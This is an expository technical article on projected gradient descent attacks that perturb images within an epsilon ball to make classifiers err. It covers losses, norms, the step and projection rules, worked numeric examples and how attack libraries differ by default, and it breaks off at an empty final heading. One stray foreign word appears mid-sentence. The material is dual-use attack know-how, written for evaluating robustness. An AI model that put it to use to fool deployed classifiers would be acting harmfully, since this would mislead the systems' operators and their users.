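# Projected gradient descent attacks within an epsilon ball

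## Adversarial examples and the constrained problem the attack solves

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. It raises the model's error in a series of small steps, and after each step it moves the altered input back to within a fixed distance, ε (epsilon), of the original. Researchers use PGD mostly to test how well image classifiers withstand these changes, and also to train classifiers that withstand them better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described it as the most popular method for such tests. It is still used on newer systems. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran it against LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models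 that answer questions about pictures.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation, written δ (delta), is the changed input minus the original.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels per image, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. We write $x$ for the list and $d$ for its length, and scale every entry to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier $f$ turns $x$ into $K$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest logit.

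The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$:

$$L(f(x), y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog, frog), the picture shows a cat, and the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the loss is 0.42. If a change to the picture moved the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the probability of "cat" would fall to 0.35, the loss would rise to 1.04, and the prediction would become "dog".

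Training and attacking both follow the gradient of this loss, but with respect to different variables. In training the pictures stay fixed, and the optimiser adjusts the model's weights θ so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture so that the loss rises. The gradient that matters is therefore $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value: the rate at which the loss would change if that value alone went up a little. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training by working backwards through the network's layers, supplies this one too if it carries on to the input. Because the probabilities sum to one, the expression that Croce and Hein give for the cross-entropy loss simplifies to

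$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

A step along the loss gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others, with more weight on the wrong classes to which the model already assigns higher probability.

### The problem itself

With those pieces in place, the attacker's task is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

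The first constraint keeps the changed picture close to the original. The second keeps every pixel value in the range from black to white, so the result is still a valid picture.

The attacker wants a wrong answer but maximizes the loss, which is an imperfect but smooth substitute. Gradient methods can't use the predicted class directly because it stays constant as the image changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have more. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 guarantees a correct answer. Between these values, either can happen. A model that gives the correct class 0.40 and no other class more than 0.30 is right at a loss of 0.92, while one that gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.50 is wrong at a loss of 0.80.

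The attacker cannot expect to solve the problem exactly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of δ. The loss can therefore have many peaks inside the allowed set, and a method that climbs uphill may stop on a low one.

An attack can instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list both versions as common definitions of robustness: the worst loss within a fixed budget, and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. PGD addresses the fixed-budget version, so the user has to choose ε before running it.

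### Norms and the shapes of their balls

The constraint $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ requires a way to measure the size of δ, usually a norm. The norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. The shapes of these balls are easiest to see for an image with two pixels, with the brightness of one on the horizontal axis and of the other on the vertical.

- The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any coordinate. Its ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes.
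- The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. Its ball is a disc of radius ε.
- The L1 norm, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, is the sum of the absolute changes. Its ball is a diamond, with its four corners at distance ε from the centre along the axes.

At a corner of the L-infinity square, both pixels have changed by the full ε, while at a corner of the L1 diamond, only one has. L-infinity therefore allows a small change to every pixel, whereas L1 allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

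For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. The difference in size is modest in two dimensions but grows quickly with the number of pixels. A corner of the L-infinity ball lies at Euclidean distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image and an L-infinity radius of 0.031, this distance is about 1.7, whereas Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 models in the L2 norm with a radius of 0.5. The L1 length of the same corner is about 95, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

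Restricting the attack to these balls assumes that a small enough change leaves the picture's true class the same, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this is a highly limited model of what real attackers do. They defend it partly because it is precise, and partly because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, although one that withstands them may still fail against other kinds of change.

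### The unit 8/255

Image files commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 rescales these values to the range from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255 and ε = 8/255 is eight steps, or about 0.031. Under an L-infinity limit of that size, a pixel value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108. A value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, the maximum valid value.

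This is the usual radius for CIFAR-10 in Croce and Hein's tests. They use 4/255 for their model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes, and 0.3, or about 76/255, for the MNIST models. The MNIST radius can be this large because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits.

Papers express ε on different scales. Some use whole brightness steps, so their 16 is 16/255 here. Others use the network's input scale. The well-known panda example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) has ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness step after the network converts pixels to real numbers.

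Choosing the radius involves a trade-off. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit, states that for the one-step attack, a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD uses $\nabla_x L$, which the attacker can compute exactly only with the model's weights. It is therefore a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send inputs and read the answers.

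White-box access gives the attacker more knowledge than a real attacker would have in many deployments. Carlini and colleagues justify it by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that truly resists attackers with full knowledge also resists those with less, but the reverse does not hold.

The problem above is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a chosen class $t$, and so minimises $L(f(x+\delta), t)$ under the same constraints (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls the two goals error-generic and error-specific. The distinction matters more when there are many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial examples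 in the physical world*, 2016) observed that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also targeted the class that the model considered least likely for each image, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Its true value, for a given norm and ε, is the share for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Finding an adversarial example proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, because the search may have stopped at a low local maximum of the loss. A vulnerable input still counts as correctly classified if the search fails, so measured robust accuracy is never lower than the true value and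 is often higher.

How much higher depends on the attack. Croce and Hein re-tested published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an input as broken if any of the four breaks it. Measured accuracy under attack fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for a CIFAR-10 classifier from Mądry and colleagues, and from 31.4% to zero for another CIFAR-10 model, which Pang and colleagues had published in 2020. The models had not changed, so the drops came from the improved search. On one MNIST classifier, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a gap of more than 22% between the bounds from a version of PGD and a different attack.

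A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the epsilon ball around particular inputs. Such proofs often take too much computation for ordinary networks, but where one exists, it limits how far the true robust accuracy can fall below the measured value. The most robust MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's tests had a proven lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Most models have no useful lower bound, so only the measured accuracy is available.

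### From 2013 to 2017

The main ingredients of PGD were published four years before it became the standard attack in deep learning. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, studied classifiers that separate malicious files from legitimate ones. The attack ran gradient descent on the classifier's score, with a cap on the distance from the original file, and projected the point back onto the boundary whenever a step went past the cap. In a test on PDF malware, where the attacker could only add keywords to a file, five to ten additions almost always got it past a linear classifier. The paper also gives an early example of a weak search making models look much more robust than they are. The descent stalled on neural networks because their score was nearly flat in places, and an extra term that drew the search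 towards typical legitimate files made evasion more successful.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the subject to deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They solved the smallest-change version of the problem, using a general-purpose optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS) to minimise the L2 length of the perturbation while requiring a chosen wrong label and pixel values within [0,1]. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Random noise was far less damaging. Even when it was so heavy that people could hardly read the MNIST digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

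That optimiser needed a lot of computation, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The idea came from linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, shifting each input by ε in the right direction moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 9.6, though no input moves by more than 0.032. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network 89.4%. The step solves the constrained problem exactly for a linear two-class model but only approximately for a deep network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and not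 to find the best perturbation.

Kurakin and colleagues then took many smaller signed steps, clipping the image after each one to keep it within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range. They called this the basic iterative method. They also printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

Mądry and colleagues named the multi-step attack PGD. The attack increases the loss, which they describe as descent on the *negative* loss. The algorithm was hardly new, and Carlini and colleagues call it nearly identical to the basic iterative method apart from its random starting point. Mądry and colleagues changed the framing by setting the attacker's maximisation inside a min-max problem, whose outer part is to find weights that keep the worst-case loss low. A single formula then covered both attack and defence. They also conjectured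 that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Croce and Hein later traced some serious failures of PGD to two of its standard ingredients, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

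## One step of the attack and the complete algorithm

The best direction for a PGD step depends on both the gradient of the loss and how the attacker measures the step's length.

### The best move of a fixed length

Let $x^t$ be the image after $t$ steps, $g = \nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)$ the gradient there, and $s$ the next move. If the move is small, the loss behaves almost like a linear function:

$$L(f(x^t + s), y) \approx L(f(x^t), y) + g \cdot s, \qquad g \cdot s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i s_i$$

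Only the term $g \cdot s$ depends on the move $s$, so the attacker picks the $s$ that makes $g \cdot s$ as large as possible while $\|s\| \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

In the L-infinity norm, the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so each one should move by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the signed-gradient step, $s = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient $g$ with +1, −1 or 0.

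The L2 norm limits the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The product $g \cdot s$ equals $\|g\|_2\,\|s\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best step points along the gradient. The L1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. Changing coordinate $i$ by one unit in the direction that increases the loss raises the linearised loss by $|g_i|$, so the best step changes only the coordinate with the largest $|g_i|$.

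| Norm | Best move of length α | Rise in the linearised loss | Move for $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and α = 0.1 | Rise in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| L2 | $\alpha\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_2$ | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.32 |
| L1 | $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\, e_k$ | $\alpha \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

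Here $k$ is the position of the gradient entry with the largest absolute value, and $e_k$ is the vector with 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. We cannot rank the norms by these rises, because a ball of radius 0.1 is larger in L-infinity than in the other two.

These formulas are older than the name PGD. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) already gives the three directions and notes that L-infinity changes every entry by the same amount while L1 changes only one or a few. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses them as the steps of three parallel attacks. A single expression covers all three norms, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) shows for a general $L_p$ norm:

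$$s_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{|g_i|^{\,q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

With $p = \infty$, $q = 1$, so the power of $|g_i|$ drops out and only the sign remains. With $p = 2$, the formula reduces to the normalised gradient. As $p$ approaches 1, $q$ grows without limit and the entry largest in absolute value dominates the rest. If several entries tie for the largest, the limit divides the move equally among them, though any other division among them raises the linearised loss just as much.

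An L1 step that alters only one pixel value makes the attack slow to reach the edge of the ball. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses an L1 radius of 12 for CIFAR images. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the attack needs at least 12 steps, and usually many more.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, the signed step and the normalised step come within a term of order α² of the best possible move in their respective norms. Halving the step therefore cuts the error of the linear approximation to about a quarter. If an attacker covers a distance ε in $N$ equal steps and recomputes the gradient each time, the errors add up to order $N(\epsilon/N)^2 = \epsilon^2/N$, which is the basic reason for taking many small steps.

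The derivation fixes the length of the move in advance, which ordinary gradient descent does not do. For training weights, *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) uses a version of steepest descent that penalises long moves instead of forbidding them. The ascent version maximises $g \cdot s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|s\|^2$. Its solution has the same direction as above, but its length is proportional to the size of the gradient. In L-infinity, the solution is $(\|g\|_1/\lambda)\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. PGD keeps the direction and replaces the length with α.

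The replacement helps where the model is very confident and the gradient is tiny, because the attack still takes a full-length step. It hurts near a peak, where the gradient also shrinks but a shorter step would be better. On balance, attack designers seem to favour it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and nearly all the top-ranked methods normalised the gradient or otherwise separated its size from the step length.

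### Ascent under the name of descent

The "descent" in PGD comes from optimisation, where people usually write problems as minimisations. Descent on $-L$ subtracts a multiple of its gradient, $-g$, which is the same as adding a multiple of $g$.

Sign conventions still differ between papers. Cinà and colleagues, for example, define the attacker's loss to be large when the model classifies the input correctly, and minimise it. Combining the loss from one convention with the update from the other produces an attack that raises the model's confidence in the correct class, so the measured robust accuracy is far too high.

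### The angle between the signed step and the gradient

The signed step is the best one in L-infinity, but it does not point along the gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, work out the angle θ between the two. If no entry of $g$ is zero,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|g\|_2\,\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

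The cosine is 1 when all the entries have the same absolute value, and it falls towards $1/\sqrt{d}$ when one entry is much larger than the others in absolute value. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d$ = 3,072, that lower limit is about 0.018, or an angle of 89°. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution around zero, which may be more typical, the cosine is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the angle is about 37°.

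The cosine is always positive, so a small enough signed step raises the loss whenever the gradient is not zero. However, the step loses the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which limits the directions it can take. In two dimensions, *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) counts only eight, and four of those require an entry that is exactly zero. The number of directions grows very quickly with $d$, but a pixel that barely affects the loss still moves as far as the pixel that affects it most.

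Cheng and colleagues conclude that the sign function makes attacks inefficient. In their two-dimensional example, the gradient is $g = (0.5, 0.1)$, and the angle between it and the signed step is 33.7°. A step along $g$ with the same Euclidean length as the signed step raises the linearised loss by 0.72α, compared with 0.60α for the signed step, but it moves the first coordinate by 1.39α. If neither coordinate may move by more than α, the longest step along $g$ is (α, 0.2α), which raises the linearised loss by only 0.52α, less than the signed step does.

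Both comparisons are legitimate. The attacker chooses α freely, and the real limit is ε, so early in the attack a coordinate may well move by more than α in a step. Later the projection shortens such moves, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is then hard to say in general which direction is better. The angle alone doesn't determine this, so researchers have to test signed against raw gradients on real models.

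### The complete algorithm

An untargeted PGD attack takes the image $x$, its correct class $y$, the radius ε, the step size α and the number of steps $N$. $\Pi$ stands for the projection. The operations below follow the order of the general attack algorithm that *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses to locate faults in robustness tests.

1. If the model already misclassifies $x$, return $x$.
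2. Choose the starting point $x^0$: either $x$ itself or a random point in the ball, with its pixel values clipped to [0,1].
3. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)$.
4. Take the step $\tilde{x} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, or the L2 or L1 step from the table.
5. Project: $x^{t+1} = \Pi(\tilde{x})$, the nearest point to $\tilde{x}$ that lies in the ball and in $[0,1]^d$.
6. Run the model on $x^{t+1}$. If its answer is wrong, store the point, unless an earlier success with a higher loss is already in store. Stop here if one success is enough.
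7. Go back to line 3 until the attack has taken $N$ steps. For a random restart, go back to line 2 and draw a new starting point.
8. Return the stored adversarial example. If there is none, return the point with the highest loss and record a failure.

In line 2, the attack can start at the original, as in the basic iterative method, or at a random point, as in the attack of Mądry and colleagues. For an L-infinity ball, adding an independent random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value gives such a point. The same method would often give a point outside an L2 or L1 ball of radius ε, so those norms need a different one. A random starting point may already fool the model, so the check in line 6 should cover it too.

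Lines 6 and 8 prioritize success over loss because a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. An attack that kept only the point with the highest loss could discard a successful one.

Whether to stop at the first success depends on the attack's purpose. Measuring robust accuracy requires only one adversarial example per image, so stopping then saves computation. Tran and colleagues do so for this reason and to keep the changed image closer to the original. Someone who wants the image to fool a second model as well has reason to continue, since an image that the first model misclassifies by a wide margin is more likely to fool the second.

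Running the network takes nearly all the computation. The next iteration can reuse the forward pass from line 6 to compute its gradient, so $N$ steps from one starting point take $N$ backward passes and about $N + 1$ forward passes.

### FGSM and three steps of PGD on an invented loss

FGSM is the case of this algorithm that uses an L-infinity ball, starts at the original image and takes one step ($N = 1$) of size α = ε. That step ends on the edge of the ball, so only the projection onto the valid pixel range is still needed.

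Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by the same linearisation. One step is enough for logistic regression, a linear two-class model, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in the ball, so a second gradient would add no information. In their test, a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

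In a deep network the signs change along the way. An invented loss with two coordinates is enough to show the effect:

$$L(\delta) = -(\delta_1 - 0.3)^2 - 4(\delta_2 - 0.03)^2$$

The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.1, uses a step size of α = 0.04 and starts at δ = (0, 0). We assume the pixel range imposes no further limit. The loss peaks at (0.3, 0.03), outside the allowed square, and the best allowed point is (0.10, 0.03), where the loss is −0.0400. The gradient is $(-2(\delta_1 - 0.3),\, -8(\delta_2 - 0.03))$.

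| Step | Gradient before the step | Signs | Point after the step | Point after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0.00, 0.00) | −0.0936 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.24) | (+, +) | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) | −0.0680 |
| 2 | (0.52, −0.08) | (+, −) | (0.08, 0.00) | (0.08, 0.00) | −0.0520 |
| 3 | (0.44, 0.24) | (+, +) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) | −0.0404 |

FGSM uses only the first gradient. Both entries are positive, so it moves both coordinates by the full 0.1 to (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is −0.0596. PGD ends with the same first coordinate, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the second. The best value for the second coordinate is 0.03, and FGSM overshoots it by 0.07 because the gradient at the start gives the uphill direction but not the distance to the maximum. PGD also overshoots, but only by 0.01, and then moves back because the sign of its next gradient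 has flipped in that coordinate.

The linear approximation at the starting point predicts that the FGSM step will raise the loss by 0.1 × (0.60 + 0.24) = 0.084, but the true rise is 0.034. For the first PGD step, it predicts a rise of 0.0336, and the true rise is 0.0256. The errors are 0.050 and 0.008. Their ratio, 6.25, is exactly the square of the ratio between the step sizes.

Step 2 also shows that the sign function discards the relative sizes of the gradient entries. The second entry is less than a sixth of the first, yet both coordinates move by 0.04. The second coordinate moves past 0.03 to 0.00, which lowers the loss by 0.0032. The step raises the total loss only because the first coordinate's move adds 0.0192.

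Real classifiers show a similar gap between one step and several. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest radius they tried, 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale, but raising the radius to 32 hardly reduced it further. The basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM at every radius below 48. FGSM brought accuracy close to zero at a radius of 128, but people could not recognise those images either.

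### Aiming at a chosen class

A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen class $c$, so the update replaces $y$ with $c$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), c)\right)\right)$$

With the cross-entropy loss, a step of the targeted attack raises the logit of the chosen class $c$ relative to the others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares the untargeted attack to undoing training on the pair $(x, y)$, and the targeted attack to further training on the false pair $(x, c)$, except that the attacks change the image and keep the weights fixed.

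The success check changes too: the attack succeeds only when the model predicts $c$, not another wrong class. The update needs both changes. Reversing the step while leaving $y$ in the loss makes the model more confident in the right answer, and replacing $y$ with $c$ without reversing the step drives the model away from the intended class.

The target can be a class the attacker wants, a random class or the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes one-step attacks with random and least-likely targets, and reports that the model misclassifies more than 99% of images produced by repeated steps towards the least likely class. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can run the targeted version against several classes in turn and keep the best result. One of the strongest L-infinity attacks in the comparison by Cinà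 and colleagues works this way.

### What common libraries do by default

Most researchers run PGD from a software library, and the libraries have not always followed lines 6 and 8. Pintor and colleagues examined the PGD code in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. All four returned the last point of the run, even if the model classified that point correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. So none reliably stopped an image's run at its first success, and none kept the best point. Later releases may behave differently.

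How often an attack's final point fails after an earlier one has succeeded depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues counted such cases in attacks on 100 images per classifier. They found none for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, where the loss rose smoothly. The share was 23% for a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss very jagged, and 33% for one that applies random transformations to each image. Chance may explain some of the failures in the második case, because the model can classify the same image differently each time. A wrapper around the model can fix the problem without changing the library, by recording every image the attack tries and returning the best.

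When AutoAttack found no adversarial example, it returned the original image. This is harmless when testing a single model, but it distorts the result if someone then uses the output to attack another model, because many of the images would be unchanged.

The random start is usually an option. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* lists a setting that turns it on or off. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, includes the random start in the formula for PGD but turns it off in the sample code, which takes two steps of 4/255 with ε = 8/255. The sample only illustrates how to call the function, but anyone who copied it into an evaluation would run a very weak attack. Old Foolbox results also need care because, according to *Foolbox* (2017), the library's attacks tuned their own settings to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the model, so users did not set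 a fixed ε.

Default settings can also greatly change the results of the same attack. Cinà and colleagues ran each implementation with its defaults and a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100% if it matches, on every image, the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the comparison. For Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the L1 score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and 26% with ART's. Their wrapper saved the best point both times, so the last-point fault can't be the cause. They traced the gap to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search had reached small radii. At a single fixed ε with no limit on computation, extra starts can only help, so the low score is weak evidence of how ART performs in ordinary use.

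On ImageNet, the L-infinity score for APGD was 39.1% with the original code and 97% with a library called AdvLib. By default, AdvLib maximises a different loss, built from differences between logits. Because implementations can differ this much, the name of an attack is not enough to reproduce a result. According to the CleverHans manual, users should report the library version and the value of every setting along with the accuracy.

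## Projection onto the norm ball and the valid pixel range

The projection after each PGD step returns the allowed point nearest in Euclidean distance, even if the ball is defined by the L-infinity or L1 norm. Let $v = \tilde{x} - x$ be the perturbation after the step and $\delta$ the perturbation after the projection. If $v$ already satisfies the constraints, then $\delta = v$.

### Clipping, rescaling and thresholding

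In the L-infinity norm, every coordinate has its own limit, so the projection clips the coordinates one at a time:

$$\delta_i = \max(-\epsilon, \min(v_i, \epsilon))$$

With ε = 0.1, the perturbation (0.12, −0.03, −0.25) becomes (0.1, −0.03, −0.1).

In the L2 norm, the projection shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction:

$$\delta = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right)$$

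The vector (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so projecting it onto the L2 ball of radius ε = 0.1 scales it by one fifth, to (0.06, 0.08). Clipping both coordinates at 0.1 would give (0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.141 and lies outside the ball.

Rescaling would also bring a point into the L1 ball, but not to the nearest point. The L1 projection takes the same amount θ off every absolute value and stops at zero:

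$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \theta,\, 0)$$

The cuts are equal because Euclidean distance sums squares, so one large cut moves the point further than several small ones with the same total. A coordinate that reaches zero can't shrink any further, so the rest of the total must come from the other coordinates.

It remains to find θ. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, sort the absolute values from largest to smallest, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$, and compute

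$$\rho = \max\left\{ j : \mu_j - \frac{1}{j}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{j} \mu_r - \epsilon\right) > 0 \right\}, \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{\rho} \mu_r - \epsilon\right)$$

where ρ is the number of coordinates that stay above zero. Take $v$ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.5. The expression in the braces is 0.5 for $j = 1$, 0.1 for $j = 2$ and −0.067 for $j = 3$, so ρ = 2 and θ = (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. The projection is (0.4, 0.1, 0), at a distance of 0.30 from $v$. Halving every coordinate would give (0.3, 0.15, 0.05), which also has L1 length 0.5 but lies 0.34 away.

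Sorting takes time of order $d \log d$. Duchi and colleagues also give a version that skips the sort and takes expected time proportional to $d$. It picks an entry at random, separates the larger entries from the smaller ones, uses the sum of the larger ones to determine which group contains the cut-off, and repeats the search in that group. Their intended uses included text classifiers with two million features. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, either version takes little time compared with a pass through the network.

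### Adding the pixel range

The changed image must also stay in $[0,1]^d$. For L-infinity the two constraints merge into one interval per pixel value:

$$x^{t+1}_i = \min\big(\max(\tilde{x}_i,\; l_i),\; h_i\big), \qquad l_i = \max(0,\, x_i - \epsilon), \quad h_i = \min(1,\, x_i + \epsilon)$$

The limits depend only on the original image, so the attack can compute them once. Clipping to these limits gives the exact projection. Clipping to the ball and the pixel range separately, in either order, gives the same result.

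For L2 and L1, many implementations project onto the ball and then clip to [0,1]. The result always satisfies both constraints, because clipping can only move a coordinate back towards its original value, but it is often not the nearest point that does. When clipping reduces the change to one pixel, the others could change more without the perturbation exceeding ε, but this method leaves them as they are.

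| Norm and ε | Original $x$ | Perturbation $v$ | δ after projecting, then clipping | δ after the exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | (0.95, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.05, 0.08), length 0.094 | (0.05, 0.087), length 0.1 |
| L1, 0.5 | (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0), length 0.3 | (0.2, 0.25, 0.05), length 0.5 |

Reversing the order does not help in general. In the L2 example, clipping first and then rescaling gives (0.012, 0.099), which lies on the boundary of the ε-ball but is farther from $v$ than either point in the table.

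To write down the exact projections, let $r_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has in the direction of its change: $1 - x_i$ if $v_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. The sign of each $\delta_i$ is that of $v_i$, and the sizes are

$$\text{L2:}\;\; |\delta_i| = \min(c\,|v_i|,\; r_i) \qquad\qquad \text{L1:}\;\; |\delta_i| = \max\big(0,\, \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big)$$

In the L2 formula, $c$ is the largest number up to 1 that keeps the length of δ within ε, and bisection finds it. The L1 formula comes from *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021). In that formula, λ is zero if the capped perturbation already fits into the ball, and otherwise λ makes the L1 length exactly ε. As λ grows, the L1 length falls piecewise linearly, and its slope can change only at the values $|v_i|$ and $|v_i| - r_i$. Sorting these $2d$ values therefore locates the linear piece that contains the right λ in $O(d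 \log d)$ time, the same order as projecting onto the ball alone.

### What the shortcut costs in L1

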